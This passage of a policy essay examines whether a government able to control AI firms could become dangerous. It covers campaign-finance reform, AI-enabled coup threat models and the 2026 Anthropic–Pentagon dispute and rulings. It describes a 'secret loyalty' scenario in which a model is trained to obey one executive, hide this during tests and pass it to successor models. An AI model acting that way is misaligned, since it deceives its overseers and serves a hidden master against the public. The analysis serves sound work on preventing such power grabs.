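AI firms don't completely control Congress, as the 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws showed, so it could pass some of these reforms. But political reforms threaten politicians as well as companies. Sitting members won under the existing rules, and Seattle's vouchers brought its incumbents more challengers.

Voters can bypass the legislature in about half the states. Seattle's vouchers, Arizona's disclosure law and Montana's initiative all came from ballot measures. Moore told Bloomberg Government that Montana was attractive because a ballot campaign there needs no approval from unions, business or party leaders. Industry groups tried to stop the vote, but the Montana Supreme Court unanimously dismissed their challenge, according to News From The States. The US has no national ballot initiative, however, and states can't raise the pay of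 federal AI testers or change federal antitrust law.

In 2021 the House passed the For the People Act, which would have matched small donations six to one and strengthened disclosure rules, but the Senate vote was 50 to 50, ten votes short of overcoming a filibuster. The Democrats who take over both chambers in January will face the same filibuster rule and a Republican president. At least 100 members of the new Congress have promised to refuse money from corporate PACs, according to TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026). They give up little by promising this, because a corporate PAC can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election and super PACs can still spend millions to help that candidate. Voting for matching funds would be better evidence that they want to rely less on corporate money.

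Scandals have led Congress to change these rules before. It banned corporate gifts to federal candidates in 1907, after an investigation revealed that insurance companies had secretly funded presidential campaigns. In 1974, after Watergate, it passed the limits at issue in *Buckley*.

The reforms that increase expertise could pass sooner because they don't threaten any lawmaker's seat. A bipartisan draft already included higher pay for federal AI testers, a senior Republican is sponsoring whistleblower protection, and Congress would only have to fund the Office of Technology Assessment to revive it. A congressional office with its own technical advisers would have less reason to ask Anthropic what a bill should say, though super PACs would have as much money as before.

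## Could a government strong enough to control AI firms become the greater danger?

Better-paid testers, protected whistleblowers and publicly owned computers would make officials less dependent on AI firms and make it easier to give those firms orders. Libertarians fear such power, and so do some AI safety researchers who otherwise want governments to restrain AI companies. Beyond ordinary government failure, they worry that officials who controlled very capable AI might be able to end democracy.

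### The objection

The objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever controls the most capable AI will have great power.
2. A regulator that can stop AI firms can also favour some, punish others or take over their models.
3. Elected governments sometimes turn abusive.
4. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI could remove that need.
5. Therefore, a government strong enough to control AI firms could become more dangerous than the firms.

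Broadcasting shows how officials can misuse a regulator's power. American television stations need licences, originally to prevent signal interference. In 1972, while the *Washington Post* was investigating Watergate, President Nixon said privately that the company that owned the paper would have trouble renewing its television licences. Some of his allies soon challenged the licences of two of the company's stations. The challenges failed, but the company's share price fell sharply. In 2007 Venezuela's government refused to renew the licence of a channel that opposed President Hugo Chávez, who had won a fair election nine years earlier. A president with similar power over AI could approve only models that praised him.

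Democracies have often survived abuses of power by their own leaders because those leaders needed other people to cooperate. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the building and that he had not done so. The lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon backed down about six hours after declaring it. Armed robots that obeyed only the president might have removed the lawmakers before they could vote.

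Surveillance has also needed many willing people. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or one for every 180, and even more informers. AI that read messages and compared records could watch a whole population with far fewer people.

A government of this kind might also be very hard to remove. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian governments seldom fell to popular revolt, and that some ended because new leaders lost faith in the system. He warned that people who want a more powerful government to prevent other catastrophes may make permanent tyranny more likely.

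These are good reasons to fear a powerful state, but whether it is the greater danger also depends on what powerful companies might do if the state were weak. Companies have governed people by force before. In the early nineteenth century the East India Company ruled much of India with an army of about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice the size of the British army.

### How a few people could seize power

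In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider officials and company leaders together. They describe three ways advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy.

| Danger | How it works | Who is best placed to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | AI replaces soldiers and officials, and openly obeys one leader | Heads of state and military commanders |
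| Secret loyalty | Developers train AI that seems to obey its users but serves someone else | Leaders of AI companies |
| Exclusive access | A few people keep the best AI for planning, hacking or designing weapons to themselves | Company leaders and senior officials |

A secret loyalty would be the hardest to notice. Suppose a chief executive has his company train a model to obey him above everyone else and to hide this during tests. If that model then does most of the training of the next one, it can pass the loyalty on without any engineer having to know. The army buys the new model for its drones after the usual security checks. The drones would then obey the chief executive instead of their officers whenever he chose.

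In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson describes three routes to power. Plotters could turn an existing army's AI against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances one at a time. The last route needs the least new technology, because a leader who already commands the police and the civil service gains from surveillance and automated paperwork long before robot armies exist. A company building its own army would have to hide factories as well as software.

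The analysis shows what is possible but does not reliably estimate how likely it is. Fully replacing soldiers and officials would require much more capable machines than armies have now. But each necessary step could look reasonable at the time, since a government might automate its army to save lives and its offices to save money. The plotters would also be taking a risk, because without human subordinates to restrain the AI, they could not be sure that it would hand power to them.

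Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers:

- train models to refuse to help with a coup, and enforce rules against such misuse inside the company
- have auditors look for secret loyalties
- share their most capable systems with several groups, so that no small circle has them to itself

They recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Someone outside a company must inspect its models to find a secret loyalty, so a state too weak to inspect AI firms would be exposed to a danger libertarians should fear. But inspecting companies won't stop a president who openly orders AI that obeys only him. Legislators and judges would have to stop him, and they need their own information about what AI the executive has bought.

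### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026 the American company Anthropic and the U.S. military fought over who could set limits on AI. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

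On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

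Amodei refused on 26 February. He thought AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be vital. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The government could therefore promise to use Claude only lawfully and still do much of what he objected to.

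The government's best argument is that nobody elected Amodei. After the California ruling, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, said a company embedded in military systems should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. If that is accurate, a commander under attack might have had to wait for the company's answer. But Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, so the government could have avoided the problem by ending the contract.

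On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress’ Job* explains that this could have stopped Amazon, a military contractor, from hosting Claude on its servers.

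The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about a revised contract and said "we are very close here".

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts:

| | Procurement law of 2010 | Supply chain law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An adversary's sabotage or subversion | Manipulation of a product by any person |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
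| Decision | Illegal (27 August) | Lawful, by 2 to 1 (25 September) |
| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | The judge struck down the label, the wider federal ban and the contractor boycott | The label remains, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept secret access to deployed models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The appeals court reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't use old versions forever, so the court did not need to find secret access. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority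 as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The two decisions can both stand because the laws define risk differently, but the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term explains why the department would stop buying from the company, but not why it would ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic or why officials kept negotiating with a supposed saboteur. Lin's finding of retaliation therefore fits the events of February and March better. Wildeford took a similar view at the time in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, calling the department's principle legitimate but its strategy terrible.

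The dispute is still in the courts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even a complete victory might not bring the military back as a customer. According to MeriTalk, Michael said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic.

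### Can companies restrain the state, or the state companies?

Anthropic was in an unusually strong position to restrain the government. Wildeford noted that Claude was the only frontier model known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks when the dispute began. Even so, Anthropic's refusal could not stop the government from turning to other suppliers, which Hegseth said had never raised such concerns. Anthropic also had only the contract to enforce its limits, since it could not see the military's prompts to Claude or switch the model off.

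A company that could switch off an army's AI would restrain the government more effectively, but it could also blackmail the government or help overthrow it. Voters should therefore want AI companies to lack that ability, even though a well-intentioned company could then do less to protect them from the government.

The refusal did make the issue public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused the Pentagon of trying to "bully a leading U.S. company". Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from the libertarian Cato Institute, technology trade groups, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. In Washington, only AFPI filed an outside brief for the government. But public argument protects people only if someone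 with legal power acts on it.

Officials used procurement laws to threaten Anthropic's survival in order to remove the company's safeguards, and they needed no AI regulator to do it. A government can therefore punish AI firms even if it doesn't regulate AI, and the firms that refuse its demands may have the most to fear. A libertarian can fairly reply that a regulator would give a vindictive president another way to punish companies. Whether that would be dangerous depends on how legislators divide and limit the regulator's powers.

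### Dividing power

The oldest answer is to keep any one person from using the state's full power. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him return them within two months. Judge Lin also acted quickly at first. She blocked the government's measures in March, and the administration removed the labels covered by her order and cleared the way for agencies to use Claude again, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

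But the second label remained in force. Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend that label, after weighing the financial harm to one company against interference with the military during a war. Judges often defer to the executive in wartime, and a leader planning to seize power could claim an emergency to seek the same deference.

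Dividing power among agencies worked worst. Within about a week of Trump's post, the Treasury, the State Department and the health department had moved to drop Claude. So had the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress set up to be independent of the president. An AI regulator with the same legal form would probably have obeyed too. States are more independent because a president can't dismiss a governor. They also run elections and most police forces, though they have little say over what the military buys.

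Congress could do the most by legislating on whether the government may use AI for mass domestic surveillance or let weapons choose targets on their own. Legal limits would bind every supplier and every future president. They would also answer AFPI's complaint, because elected legislators would have set them. The UnPopulist argues that Anthropic was doing Congress's job when it tried to set such limits in a contract.

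Dividing power within government can make it harder to stop a dangerous company. If a court, an agency and a legislature must all agree before anyone stops a model, the company needs only one of them on its side. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring fewer approvals for some powers than for others. One official could order a short pause, as the FRONTIER Act would allow. An order to hand a model over to the government should first need the approval of Congress or a judge, because it adds to the government's own power in a way that a pause does not.

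### Dispersing AI widely

Some libertarians and supporters of open-weight models would rather prevent any monopoly on AI. If thousands of organisations could run the best models, a president could not gain control of AI by threatening five companies, and no chief executive could keep the best system to himself. Journalists could use AI to examine government records, and citizens could use it to defend their computers against government hackers.

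However, having the same model doesn't give people the same power. A government running a million copies in its data centres would still have a great advantage over a charity running ten, and only the government would have drones. Open models would also do little against a leader who already commands the army.

Wide dispersal can greatly increase the risk of catastrophic accidents and misuse, because one reckless or malicious user may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose five developers hold a model that could help to cause one, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting that happen. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. If 10,000 more careful organisations have the model instead, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, the yearly risk rises to 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the holders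 as independent, but it shows that greater care by each holder may not offset a large increase in their number. Dispersal is far safer for models that could not cause such harm, and for abilities that mostly help defenders, such as finding flaws in one's own software.

The proposal by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar to share the best systems with several groups is a compromise. Congress's auditors, the courts, outside safety researchers and rival companies might have secure access to a model that the public could not download. Giving twenty such groups access would add much less risk than giving it to 10,000, and each could use the model to check what the others were doing with it. The groups would need to be independent, since twenty agencies that answered to one president would do very little to disperse power.

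### Rules for only the largest developers

The last answer is to give the regulator power over very few companies and very few dangers. Most American proposals already exempt small developers. A student, a newspaper or a start-up would never need the regulator's permission, so officials could not use an AI licence to silence them. Limiting its power this way also keeps most of the regulator's attention on the companies whose models are likely to be most dangerous, though it will miss a small developer that finds a cheap way to match those models.

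Rules that cover only large developers do less to stop officials from taking control of AI itself. If five companies have all the best models, a president needs the obedience of only five chief executives. The rules neither create nor reduce that concentration, so a country also needs competing suppliers and limits on how its government may use AI.

Legislators also have to expect officials to stretch narrow wording. Congress was worried about attacks on military systems when it passed the 2010 procurement law, and the department's instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The 2018 law uses broader terms, and the appeals court decided that it covers a supplier with good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage" and so should mean something deceptive. She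 warned that, on the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argues that the government has shown it can't be trusted with the power to label companies supply chain risks and should lose it. That would protect American companies but leave the military with fewer defences against suppliers who really are working for a foreign government. Congress could instead require evidence of deception or foreign control before officials may apply the label to an American company, and specify that an open refusal to sell something doesn't count as such evidence.

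A law on dangerous models should have similar limits. It could forbid the regulator from considering a company's political donations, its public criticism or what its chatbot says about politicians. It could also make officials publish their reasons and apply the same test to every model with the same measured abilities, so that they could not shut down a critic's model while ignoring a supporter's. If officials pause a model because it might help someone build a weapon, they should not be able to demand unrestricted military use of it as a condition of release.
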